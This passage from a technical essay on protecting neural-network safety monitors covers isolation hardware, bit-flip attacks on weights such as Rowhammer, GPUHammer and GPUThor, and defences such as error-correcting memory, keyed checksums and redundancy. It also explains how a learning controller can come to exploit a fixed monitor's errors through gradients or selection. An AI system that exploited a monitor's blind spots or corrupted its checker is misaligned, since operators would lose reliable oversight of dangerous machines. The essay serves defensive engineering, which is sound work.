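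Timing is also harder to guarantee. Nesti and colleagues note that GPUs greatly reduce the average response time but make individual delays much more variable, especially when several networks share one. The formula *E* = *D* − *R* needs the longest possible time, not the average. A monitor that usually responds in 10 milliseconds but occasionally takes 60 is useless for a 50-millisecond deadline unless something else can act in time.

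Sharing the GPU between controller and monitor would also give the controller a new way to delay the monitor. The hypervisor's tables for the main processor do not by themselves control what a GPU reads and writes, so the designers would need to protect the monitor's weights on the GPU separately. Giving the monitor its own GPU avoids much of these problems but brings back some of the weight, power use and cost that led the designers to choose a single computer.

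One compromise is to run the large monitor in a third domain and keep a small timer and backup action in the hypervisor. If the monitor's verdict were late, the timer would trigger the backup action, so a delay would cause a needless stop instead of an accident. The timer could not catch a wrong verdict that arrived on time.

### What trusted execution hardware adds

Some processors can protect a program from the hypervisor itself. Intel's SGX, for example, sets aside a region of memory, called an enclave, that no software outside it can read or change. The processor can also issue a signed statement of which code it loaded into the enclave, which is called remote attestation. If the tank's monitor ran in an enclave, someone who replaced the hypervisor could not alter the weights undetected, and the control room could confirm, before opening the feed, that the approved version was running.

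An enclave depends on the operating system or hypervisor for processor time. An attacker who controls either can stop the monitor from running, so the enclave protects the monitor's memory but not its timing. The plant would still need an independent timer that shuts off the feed when the monitor stops responding.

Arm's TrustZone suits that job better. It divides the processor into a normal and a secure "world", and designers can reserve a timer and some devices for the secure one. A temporal enforcer in the secure world could act even if the hypervisor in the normal world had failed. But the designers have to trust all the software in the secure world, so it also needs to be small.

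For large networks, some data-centre GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, offer comparable protection for the data and programs they hold. This could protect a large monitor's weights from a compromised hypervisor, but it would not make the monitor's response time more predictable. An H100 also draws hundreds of watts, far too much for a small drone.

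## Detecting altered weights in memory

A hypervisor can stop other programs from writing to the monitor's memory, and a write lock can protect the stored copy of its weights. But a bit can change without any program writing to it. Working memory usually holds each bit as a tiny electric charge, which outside influences can disturb. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists cosmic radiation and low-voltage operation as causes. Memory cells can also wear out and stick at one value. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes such "stuck-at" faults as common in memristive hardware, a newer kind of memory that stores data as electrical resistance.

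Attackers can deliberately flip bits in memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from the neighbouring rows, which may hold another program's data. The attacker never writes to the weights, so write permissions do not prevent the attack.

Weights are more exposed than most data because a computer usually loads them once and then uses them for every calculation. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes faults in weights from faults in temporary results, which the next input overwrites. A faulty weight stays in memory until somebody reloads it.

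### The effect of a single bit

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, or 14, and the format subtracts 15 to get an exponent of −1, which gives 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit changes them to 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would rarely matter. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a zero in the top exponent bit, so the first kind of error can occur in most weights in a typical network.

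Many small devices store weights as 8-bit integers, in which the top bit counts as −128. Flipping the top bit of 5 (00000101) gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5, or −123. A single flip cannot change the stored integer by more than 128, but that can still be enough to defeat the tank's monitor.

Suppose one step of the integer represents 0.02, and the network multiplies this weight by 0.5 and adds the result to its prediction. The flip lowers the prediction by 128 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1.28 bar. The network then predicts 7.32 bar instead of 8.6, so the dangerous proposal goes through. A flip in the other direction would raise the prediction and shut the feed unnecessarily.

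### Chosen flips and random flips

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, first showed how few bit flips can ruin a network with integer weights. They searched for the most damaging bits in ResNet-18, an image classifier, and simulated flipping them. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, physically flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card with error correction switched off. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested, but one flip in the right place could disable an image classifier. They made 50 attempts on each network, with the flip landing on a different weight each time, and reported the most damaging result. On average, eight attempts were enough to cut a network's accuracy by more than 99%.

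Most published tests have used image classifiers, and unlike with a monitor, nothing acts on their mistakes. Two tests from 2026 used networks that control machines. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Zhao and colleagues altered the network in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tested it on a simulated car in four traffic situations.

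| Test | Bits flipped | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 13 chosen | Images classified correctly | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| Rakin and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 100 random | Images classified correctly | 69.5% | Less than 1 point lower |
| Lin and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 1 in the top exponent bit | Images classified correctly | 80.3% | Under 0.1% |
| Lin and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 1 in the fraction | Images classified correctly | 80.3% | 80.2% or higher |
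| Gao and colleagues, OpenVLA robot | 3 chosen | Simulated tasks completed | 88% | 0% |
| Gao and colleagues, OpenVLA robot | 300 random | Simulated tasks completed | 88% | 80% |
| Zhao and colleagues, OpenPilot | 2 chosen | Simulated drives ending in a collision | 0% | 85.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, OpenPilot | 2 random | Simulated drives ending in a collision | 0% | 0% |

Robot networks that build up a movement over several steps were much harder to break, failing only after about 100 to 300 chosen flips. Gao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm. After 100 chosen flips, it completed none of 20 tasks, compared with 14 before the attack and 16 after random flips. They made the flips in software, so the test shows their effect but not that an attacker could produce them.

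None of these networks was used to veto another controller's actions. The closest published case is probably *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), which examines ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. It uses formal verification to identify the weights that are vulnerable to a bit flip, and finds a higher proportion of vulnerable weights in the early layers. Such work is still unusual. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), research on verifying networks studies changes to their inputs, although several of the failures that worry certification authorities change their weights.

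A defence that copes with random flips from radiation may be useless against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. A small monitor may also tolerate random flips less well than ResNet-18 did. That network has nearly 12 million weights, while the tank's network has only about 2,000, so each of its weights probably has more influence on the result.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits beside the data and uses them to find and repair a flipped bit. For example, four data bits can be arranged in a two-by-two grid, with a check bit for each row and column that is 1 if that row or column contains an odd number of ones.

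| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Column check** | 0 | 1 | |

If the top-left bit flips, the checks for row 1 and column 1 both fail, and the memory repairs the bit where they cross. If both bits in row 1 flip, the two column checks fail but neither row check does, so the memory can detect the error but not locate it. If every bit except the bottom-right one flips, the checks for row 2 and column 2 fail. They cross at the only correct bit, so the memory wrongly flips that one too.

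Real memory uses a more compact code with similar limits. On Nvidia's workstation cards, one check byte protects 16 bytes of data. The code corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but three can look like a single error. The check bits take up 6.25% of the memory, and in the GPUHammer tests, error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. This overhead is reasonable for a monitor, since random faults usually flip one bit at a time.

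Error correction is no longer a reliable defence against Rowhammer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attack that caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of Nvidia card, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. In tests on four memory banks of an A6000 with error correction switched on, the attack caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it corrected wrongly. Even after detecting an error, the card let programs use the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before stopping them.

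The GPUThor team used these errors to take control of the host computer but did not test their effect on a neural network. An attacker with that control could rewrite the monitor's weights directly, along with any check that ran on the same computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that Nvidia issued a security notice in August 2026, but that the researchers consider a complete fix impossible without new hardware.

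The attack caused no bit flips on the newer cards tested or on those with other types of memory. The attacker must also be able to run a program on the card, so a monitor with its own graphics card is much safer than one that shares a card with the controller.

### Checking groups of weights

Software can check the weights separately from the memory's error correction. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) presents a quick method that checks the weights each time the network uses them. It divides the weights into groups, adds up each group and keeps a two-bit signature of the sum, *M*. The two bits show whether *M*/128 and *M*/256, each rounded down, are odd or even. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes *M* by 128, so it always changes the first signature bit.

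As with the checksum on the tank's settings, two changes can cancel out. If a group contains the weights 5 and −100, flipping the top bit of both turns them into −123 and 28, and the sum is still −95. Li and colleagues therefore use a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract. If the second weight is subtracted, *M* is 105 before the attack and −151 after it, so the second signature bit changes. They also group weights that are far apart in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to guess which weights belong together.

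In tests on ResNet-18, the method detected on average 9.6 of every 10 chosen flips. Detecting any one flip would raise the alarm, so an attack with ten flips would rarely escape. An attack with only one or two flips is more likely to escape, particularly if it avoids the top bits. A flip in the next bit down changes *M* by 64, which changes the signature only about half the time. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who avoids the top bits needs around three times as many flips to do the same damage, and that a third signature bit would catch these flips.

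On a simulated processor, the method added 1.8% to ResNet-18's running time and needed 5.6 kilobytes for signatures. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard and more thorough kind of checksum, added 9.7% and needed 36.4 kilobytes. Either check would add little running time and need little memory for the tank's network, so there is little reason to choose the weaker one.

Testing a sample of the network's behaviour is not an adequate substitute for checking the weights themselves. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reports attacks that made ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen image with about seven bit flips, while accuracy on all other images fell by only 0.09%. A monitor altered this way could pass every routine test and fail only in the situation the attacker chose.

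Another approach is to monitor the values inside the network as it runs. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) compares a small sample of these values with a record from fault-free operation. This can reveal memory faults and also corrupted inputs, which a check on the weights cannot detect. It would probably catch a weight of 32,768 at once, but it might miss the flip that lowers the tank's predicted pressure to 7.32 bar, because that is an ordinary prediction.

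### How long a change can go unnoticed

A keyed hash of all the weights detects a change in any bit, but it takes time to compute. A network with one million one-byte weights occupies a megabyte, which a computer hashing 500 megabytes per second can process in 2 milliseconds. Repeating the check every second uses 0.2% of the processor's time.

If a weight changes just after the check has read it, the change goes unnoticed until the next check, about a second later. A fault at a random moment would go unnoticed for half a second on average. An attacker who could write to memory might make a change right after one check and undo it before the next, which is a reason to run the checks at unpredictable times.

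Whether a second is short enough depends on the machine. If the pressure in the tank rises steadily from 7.2 to 8.6 bar over ten seconds, it gains only 0.14 bar in the first second, and the backup action can still prevent an accident. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the most damaging flips led to a hazard in 3.6 seconds and a collision in 5.1, which also leaves some time to react. The drone flying towards a fence at 10 metres per second has much less time. It needs 5 metres to stop and would cover 10 before the check found the fault. Checking in every 50-millisecond cycle would solve this, but it would take 4% of the processor's time.

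Larger networks make frequent checks impractical:

| Number of one-byte weights | Time for one check | Processor time used by a check every second |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (the tank's network) | 0.004 ms | 0.0004% |
| 1 million | 2 ms | 0.2% |
| 50 million | 100 ms | 10% |
| 8 billion | 16 s | Not possible |

A designer could check the most sensitive weights often and the others occasionally. Gao and colleagues provide some support for this. On one robot network, protecting 5.3% of the weights raised the number of flips needed to break it from 3 to 100, even when the attacker searched again among the unprotected weights.

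The check has to read the copy of the weights that the processor uses, because hashing the file on disk would miss a bit flip in working memory. The check should also cover the limit, the monitor's program and the scale factors that convert stored integers into weights, since halving one scale factor halves every weight that depends on it. The checking program needs protection too, for example in a separate domain under the hypervisor, because the Triton malware altered the check it had to pass.

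### Keeping several copies

If one of three stored copies of the weights differs from the other two, the computer uses the version those two share. The monitor keeps working without interruption, and the computer can repair the bad copy immediately.

Keeping three copies of the weights triples the memory they need, and running all three networks and voting on their predictions would also triple the computing. For 2,000 weights, the extra memory and computing are trivial. *NAPER* (2025), a redundancy scheme for networks with strict deadlines, can recover from any number of flips as long as they affect only one of its models in each layer. The same condition applies to triple copies in general. It is a reasonable assumption for radiation but less so for an attacker, who could try to flip the same bit in two copies. Keeping the copies in separate memory chips would make this harder.

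*SANAI* (2026) avoids most of the extra memory by storing keyed check bits inside less important weights. In one test, protecting about a quarter of an image classifier kept its accuracy at 95.0% when 6% of the bits in the protected layers flipped. But the test assumed that no errors reached the weights carrying the check bits, and radiation or an attacker could alter those weights too.

### Start-up checks and remote attestation

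Verified start-up makes sure a computer starts with approved software. Each program checks the next one before starting it, and the first is stored in read-only memory. On the tank's computer, the first program would check the hypervisor, the hypervisor would check the monitor's program, and the monitor's program would check the weights. If any check failed, the feed would stay shut.

A check that runs only at startup cannot detect a bit that flips an hour later. The NF-15B's checksum had this gap because the flight computers recomputed it only when the pilot first engaged the research mode. A plant may run for years between restarts, so it also needs repeated checks during operation.

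In remote attestation, the control room sends a new random number, and protected hardware in the monitor's computer returns a signed message containing that number and a hash of the software and weights. Because the number changes each time, an attacker can't reuse a recorded reply.

The signed hash may be out of date, however, because many systems calculate it when they load the software and then repeat the same value on request. After a flip in working memory, such a computer would still report the hash of the approved weights. Attestation can reveal the flip only if the computer hashes the weights again for each request and the control room asks often enough. Attestation is therefore better for finding a wrong version across many plants than for stopping a dangerous action in time. The local check should be able to trigger the backup action without waiting for the control room.

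### Reloading, backing up and shutting down

Li and colleagues mention three responses to a detected attack: halting the system, fetching a clean copy of the weights or handing over to a second system. They prefer to set every weight in the affected group to zero, which is faster. In their tests, ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and zeroing brought it back to 60.7% with the settings that added the least overhead. This would be useful in a car that had to keep steering until it could stop. It is a poor choice for the tank's monitor, because zeroing leaves a network that nobody has tested or approved, and a safe backup action is available.

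The best sequence for the tank is probably as follows:

1. Take the backup action at once, because the monitor's last few decisions may have been wrong.
2. Save a copy of the altered weights, so that investigators can tell a random fault from an attack.
3. Reload the approved weights from locked storage and check them again.
4. Return control to the normal controller if the check succeeds.
5. Keep the process shut down if the check fails, or if the same alarm returns within a set time.

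Reloading the weights fixes a temporary fault but not a stuck memory cell, which will corrupt the new copy too. Repeated alarms may also mean that an attacker is still present. In either case, someone needs to inspect the machine before it restarts.

A hash check raises an alarm for harmless changes to the weights as well as dangerous ones. Random bit flips rarely affect a large network much, so most of the alarms they trigger would be for changes that make no practical difference. The computer can't quickly distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones, so it should treat them all alike, which makes it important how much disruption each response causes.

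False alarms would also interrupt production. They can come from an error in reading the memory, damage to the stored reference, or an authorised update that left the old reference in place. A check every second means about 31.5 million checks a year. If one in ten million gave a false alarm, the plant would have about three a year. If each caused an eight-hour shutdown, the plant would lose about 25 hours of production a year. If the tank could reload and resume within five seconds, it would lose about 16 seconds. Repeating a failed check once before acting would remove many false alarms and take another 2 milliseconds for a megabyte of weights.

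Attackers can also exploit the response. On the A6000, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one forced the card to reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that if each recovery took 18 minutes, a cloud computer would be down 22.7% of the time. Operators facing that much downtime would be tempted to turn the check off. An independent backup, such as a second monitor on a separate computer, would let the plant keep running safely while operators dealt with the cause.

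### A valid hash and a bad monitor

A valid hash shows that the weights are the ones somebody approved, but not that they were good. The network that predicts a pressure half a bar too low when the gas arrives cold would pass the check every second for years, and so would a network whose weights an insider had altered before the engineers calculated the reference hash.

The hash also can't detect errors outside the data it covers. A flipped bit in a temporary result could still cause one wrong prediction, and a false gauge reading could cause many. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the approved network makes the right decisions, including in situations that a changing controller might create after testing ends.

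## A fixed monitor over a controller that keeps learning

A monitor can become less effective even if its weights, limits and code stay as approved. The share of dangers it catches depends on which dangers the controller creates, and a controller that keeps learning creates different ones over time.

### How learning reaches the monitor

The most direct route is shared weights, as in the NVIDIA patent's suggestion of merging several networks into one.

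Gradients are a less obvious way the monitor can be changed. A gradient gives the direction to change each weight to reduce an error. Suppose a very simple monitor predicts the tank's pressure by adding *wu* to the present pressure, where *u* is the proposed valve opening in percent and *w* is a weight of 0.028. At 7.2 bar and an opening of 50%, it predicts 8.6 bar. A program that trains both the controller and the monitor to lower the prediction to 8 bar can reduce *u* to about 29%, which makes the tank safer, or reduce *w* to 0.016, which changes only the prediction.

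The controller also affects the training data of a monitor that learns during operation, as in the earlier example of a tank whose pressure never passed 7 bar.

Finally, retraining can select controllers that benefit from the monitor's fixed errors. For example, the network that predicts half a bar too low when the gas arrives cold would predict 8.0 bar for a proposal that would actually raise the pressure to 8.5. The monitor would approve it, even though the tank can safely hold only 8.4 bar. If the controller is rewarded for filling quickly, training will favour versions that fill fastest when the gas is cold. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the controller having access to the monitor's weights.

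| Route | Does freezing the monitor's weights close it? | Does isolation close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Yes, but the controller can no longer change those weights either | Yes, because each network has its own copy |
| Gradients | Yes, although they can still pass through the frozen weights and show the controller how to lower its score | Yes, if the training program can neither read nor write the weights |
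| Training data | Yes | No, because the data come from the plant |
| Selection | No | No |

Selection remains possible because it needs only the monitor's decisions. Even if the controller doesn't receive these directly, the plant's behavior reveals them to the controller, because the plant behaves differently when the monitor rejects a proposal.

### A switching rule that holds for any controller

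One solution is a monitor whose guarantee does not depend on what the controller has learned. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, describes a neural controller that learns during operation under separate, fixed switching logic. A verified backup controller takes over when necessary. The main controller then learns from its mistake and gets control back, whereas in the older Simplex design the backup kept control until somebody re-enabled the main controller.

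Write *f*(*s*, *a*) for the state one time step after the controller takes action *a* in state *s*. The recoverable region *R* contains the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The monitor must switch to the backup whenever

> *f*(*s*, *a*) is outside *R*.

One of the test systems is a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors, which drives to a target among 12 round obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 0.2 metres to stop. The designers add a safety distance of 0.2 metres, plus 0.01 metres for anything that protrudes between two sensor beams. When the rover is at top speed, the monitor therefore takes over if the proposed action would bring the nearest reading below 0.41 metres. The backup controller brakes, turns the rover to a safe heading and drives on. The neural controller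 gets control back only when the nearest reading is at least 0.81 metres.

The retraining works as follows:

1. At every time step, a training module records the action that the neural controller proposes, with some random noise added to the recorded copy.
2. The module simulates one time step to see where that action would lead.
3. It gives the action a reward of −20,000 if it would trigger the monitor and 10,000 if it would reach the target. Any other action gets −1 minus 20 times the distance to the target.
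4. While the backup is driving, the module uses these samples to update the neural controller's weights.

Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The monitor intervened in 456 of these runs, which gave the controller about 71,000 updates. They then tested several versions of the controller without the monitor, each from the same 1,000 starting points.

| Updates during operation | Runs that would have triggered the monitor | Runs that reached the target |
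|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover actually met.

The second system was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin is dangerous and the device cannot remove it, so the backup action turns the pump off. The team deliberately undertrained the controller. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In tests from 1,000 starting points, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

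Phan and colleagues used a simulated pendulum to compare two ways of training a controller when it proposes an unrecoverable action. One method penalised the controller, while the other substituted the backup's action and trained the controller on that. Controllers trained on substituted actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. A monitor that silently corrects a controller during training may therefore leave it dependent on the corrections.

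Because the switching rule uses only a model of the machine and the known behaviour of the backup, the machine stays safe whatever the neural controller learns, provided both are right. But the penalty trains the controller to avoid triggering the monitor, and this matches avoiding danger only where the monitor is right. A thin pole between two of the rover's sensor beams would break the 0.01-metre assumption, and the controller would receive no penalty for driving at it. The obstacles in the tests were all at least half a metre wide, so the results do not show how the controller would learn when obstacles can fit between the beams.

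### The driving simulation from City, University of London

For most monitors on real roads, nobody has a proof that covers every proposal the controller could make, so engineers measure the share of dangerous situations the monitor catches. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether that share stays the same when the controller improves.

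The researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network controller drove the car, and a separate monitor used LiDAR to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and braked if a collision was close. The monitor contained no machine learning and did not change. They saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

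The researchers first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the situation they wanted to test. The catch rate is the number of crashes the monitor prevented divided by the number that happened without it.

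These are the results with twice the normal number of vehicles:

| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Catch rate | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. With the monitor, C5 did worse than C2 at all four traffic levels, though still better than C1. Averaged over those levels, the crash rate rose from 0.154 per kilometre with C2 to 0.174 with C5. Engineers who assumed that the catch rate measured on C2 still applied would have predicted 0.107 for C5, which is 39% too low.

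The researchers did not train the controller on the monitor's alerts, so it was not learning to avoid them. They suggest that training on the alerts might make the loss worse, but they did not test this. The Neural Simplex design does train its controller on the monitor's decisions, which is a good reason to be cautious about copying its retraining step unless the monitor has a comparable proof.

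Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car was very immature, crashing every few kilometres even at its best, and they studied one training history. Their method also let the monitor prevent crashes but not cause them, as it might by braking hard in front of another car.

### How fewer hazards can lead to more accidents

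Suppose a controller creates 100 hazards in a year and the monitor catches 90% of them. After the controller is retrained, it creates only 40 hazards a year, but the monitor catches 50% of them.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 100 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% |
| Accidents | 10 | 20 |

The controller on its own has become 60% safer, but accidents have doubled from 10 to 20. The monitor would have had to catch at least 75% of the remaining hazards to keep accidents at 10.

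The catch rate can fall without accidents increasing. Suppose the original 100 hazards were 80 easy ones, all of which the monitor caught, and 20 hard ones, of which it caught half. If the controller learned only to avoid the easy ones, the catch rate would drop to 50%, but there would still be 10 accidents. For accidents to reach 20, hard hazards would have to double to 40. In the driving simulation, C5 must likewise have created more of the situations the monitor handles badly than C2 did. Engineers should therefore check the number of missed hazards of each kind as well as the overall catch rate.

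### Should the monitor learn as well?

If the controller's mistakes change, a fixed monitor will gradually miss more of them. The obvious remedy is to let the monitor learn from the hazards it missed, and there is some evidence that this works. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) used violations observed while a system ran to retrain both a neural controller and its safety certificate.

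A certificate here is a function *B* that gives each state of the machine a number. It must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever *B* is zero or more, it must also satisfy

> (rate of change of *B*) + *B* ≥ 0.

So *B* can fall no faster than 2 per second when it is 2, and no faster than 0.1 per second when it is 0.1. It can approach zero but never cross it, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state. But if the certificate is a neural network, training makes it more likely to satisfy these conditions but doesn't guarantee it. The monitor therefore checks the conditions as the machine runs, estimating the rate of change from two successive readings. If they fail at any state, the monitor adds that state to the training data.

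In one test, a simulated delivery drone flew among 1,024 others. Before retraining, it was in a safe state 93.99% of the time. Adding only the states in which it had broken the safety rule raised this to 96.61%, and also adding certificate violations raised it to 99.13%. The share of time *B* met the condition above rose from 45% to 91%.

This is a substantial improvement, but a certificate that fails 9% of the time does not prove safety. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee after retraining and could make a controller worse, though they never saw this happen. Training both networks on one combined error also opens the gradient route, because the program can reduce a violation by changing the controller, the certificate or both.

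A more cautious version, tested on a simulated ship, kept the controller fixed and retrained only the certificate. Two rounds of retraining, using 15,000 and then 20,000 recorded runs, greatly reduced the number of violations. This approach suits a protected monitor better because engineers can test the new certificate against a controller that is no longer changing.

All of this retraining took place in simulation between runs. The results support collecting missed hazards during operation and using them to prepare a new version of the monitor, but they are much weaker evidence for a monitor that rewrites its own weights while protecting a plant. An integrity check would have no approved version to compare such a monitor with, and the controller's behavior would determine much of the monitor's training data. Regulators may also restrict online learning. For a monitor that can stop a dangerous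 process, freezing the weights and releasing tested corrections seems better, provided that the corrections arrive before the catch rate falls too far.

A frozen monitor can also check whether its own certificate still applies. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that repeatedly calculates every state the machine could reach in the near future and verifies the certificate for only those states. If the verification fails, the monitor can trigger a backup action. It doesn't need access to the controller, so it can keep working after the controller changes.

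The region has to extend far enough ahead to leave time to act. If the backup needs one second and the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the check must cover the next 1.2 seconds and finish before the next reading arrives. The guarantee also holds only if the calculated region contains the machine's real path. Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a satellite docking problem and found that it added little computing time.

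### Scrivens's argument against learned gates

Another way to deal with a changing controller is to check each new version before it runs. In two preprints, Arsenios Scrivens argues that a classifier, a program that learns to sort changes into safe and unsafe, cannot do this indefinitely. The theory is in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), and the tests are in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026).

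Let *δₙ* be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th change if it is unsafe, and *tₙ* the probability that it accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of all the *δₙ* to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of all the *tₙ* to be infinite, so that improvement never stops. The theorem shows that if safe and unsafe changes overlap in a certain sense,

> *tₙ* ≤ *C δₙ^β*,

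where *C* is a constant and *β* is less than 1. For example, let *C* be 2, *β* be 0.75 and *δₙ* be 1/*n*². Then *tₙ* is at most 2/*n*^1.5, and these values add up to about 5.2 however long the system runs. The gate becomes so strict that it eventually accepts almost nothing.

Scrivens instead proposes accepting any change that keeps the controller close to one already verified as safe. Suppose the verified controller stays at least a distance *m* from every obstacle in the test scenarios, and changing its weights by one unit moves its path by at most *L*. Any controller whose weights differ from the verified controller's by less than *m*/*L* must then also avoid the obstacles in those scenarios.

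In the main experiment, a network with 240 weights steered a simulated robot. All 18 classifiers that Scrivens tried either let through too many unsafe changes or rejected nearly everything. The distance rule, with *m* = 0.326 and *L* = 44.57, which give a radius of 0.0073, accepted all 500 changes with no errors.

However, the two methods were tested on different changes: the classifiers on random changes with a typical total size of about 0.155, or 21 times the radius, and the distance rule on changes about 30 times smaller. When Scrivens tested the distance rule on changes of the larger size, it accepted none. All 500 of the small changes were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well, and the comparison mainly shows that small changes to a safe controller are usually safe.

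To allow larger improvements, the system can verify the controller again whenever it reaches the edge of the permitted distance, then measure distance from that point. This worked in most tests, but with obstacles around a simulated robot arm, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes out of 400. The larger test, on a language model with 7.6 billion weights, used estimates of *L* instead of proven values. When Scrivens checked that model with 50 test prompts, 20 of 49 full checks failed, and the final version did not pass. Scrivens acknowledges that nobody tested changes designed to defeat the rule.

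The theorem is also limited by its main assumption, that any set of changes with some chance of containing a safe one also has some chance of containing an unsafe one. That is plausible if the gate receives only a summary, such as a few test scores, because a safe controller and an unsafe one can have the same scores. But in Scrivens's set-up, each complete set of weights is either safe or unsafe, so the two groups cannot overlap when the gate receives all the weights. The theorem does not apply to the distance rule because that rule makes a yes-or-no decision based on all the weights. In principle, it might not apply to a classifier given all the weights either. Several of Scrivens's classifiers were given them and still failed, but possibly because they had at most 1,000 training examples.

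Other exceptions in the theory paper include weights restricted to a limited set of values, such as 8-bit integers, and short deployments with a generous allowance for risk. There appears to be no published independent check of the proof or replication of the experiments. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, but its argument concerns programs whose behaviour depends on the gate's own decision, so it does not confirm Scrivens's theorem. It also shows that a gate with a fixed test and a limited list of candidates can check every candidate, although the resulting guarantee covers only the test score.

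Scrivens's theorem is therefore a reason to distrust a learned gate that evaluates thousands of controller updates from summary scores. It does not apply directly to a monitor that checks individual actions, as the tank's monitor does.

### When to verify an unchanged monitor again

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers should assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learning component. This seems to remove the main attraction of runtime assurance. Whether designers can still change the controller without verifying the monitor again depends on the kind of evidence they have for the monitor.

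| Change to the controller | Monitor proven safe for any proposal | Monitor with a measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same task | Confirm that the proof's assumptions still hold | Repeat the joint tests |
| Training on the monitor's decisions | Also look for errors in the model that the controller could exploit | Repeat the joint tests with new scenarios and search for missed hazards |
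| New operating conditions, such as higher speeds or colder gas | Extend the proof to the new conditions | Repeat the joint tests in the new conditions |
| Different timing of proposals | Repeat the timing analysis | Repeat the timing analysis and the joint tests |

If a controller updates its weights every second, engineers don't have time to test it with the monitor after each update. Unless they have a proof that the monitor works for any action the controller proposes, they should let a copy of the controller learn and release its updates in batches, testing each batch with the monitor first.

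These tests take longer as the controller improves. Measuring a catch rate of 90% to within about six percentage points takes roughly 100 hazards. That requires 100,000 kilometres of driving if the controller creates a hazard every 1,000 kilometres, and a million once it improves to one every 10,000. Engineers can save time by staging hazards in simulation, but they may not think of the new kinds the controller has started to create.

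Engineers can gather some evidence during normal operation by comparing each accepted prediction with the highest pressure the tank reaches in the next ten seconds. This is a better test than counting interventions, because their number falls both when the controller becomes safer and when it finds proposals that the monitor wrongly accepts. If the true peaks begin to exceed the predictions by more than they did during approval, the engineers should pause the controller's learning, as the NF-15B's flight computers could, and test the monitor again before releasing another update.

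## Updating a protected monitor, and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024

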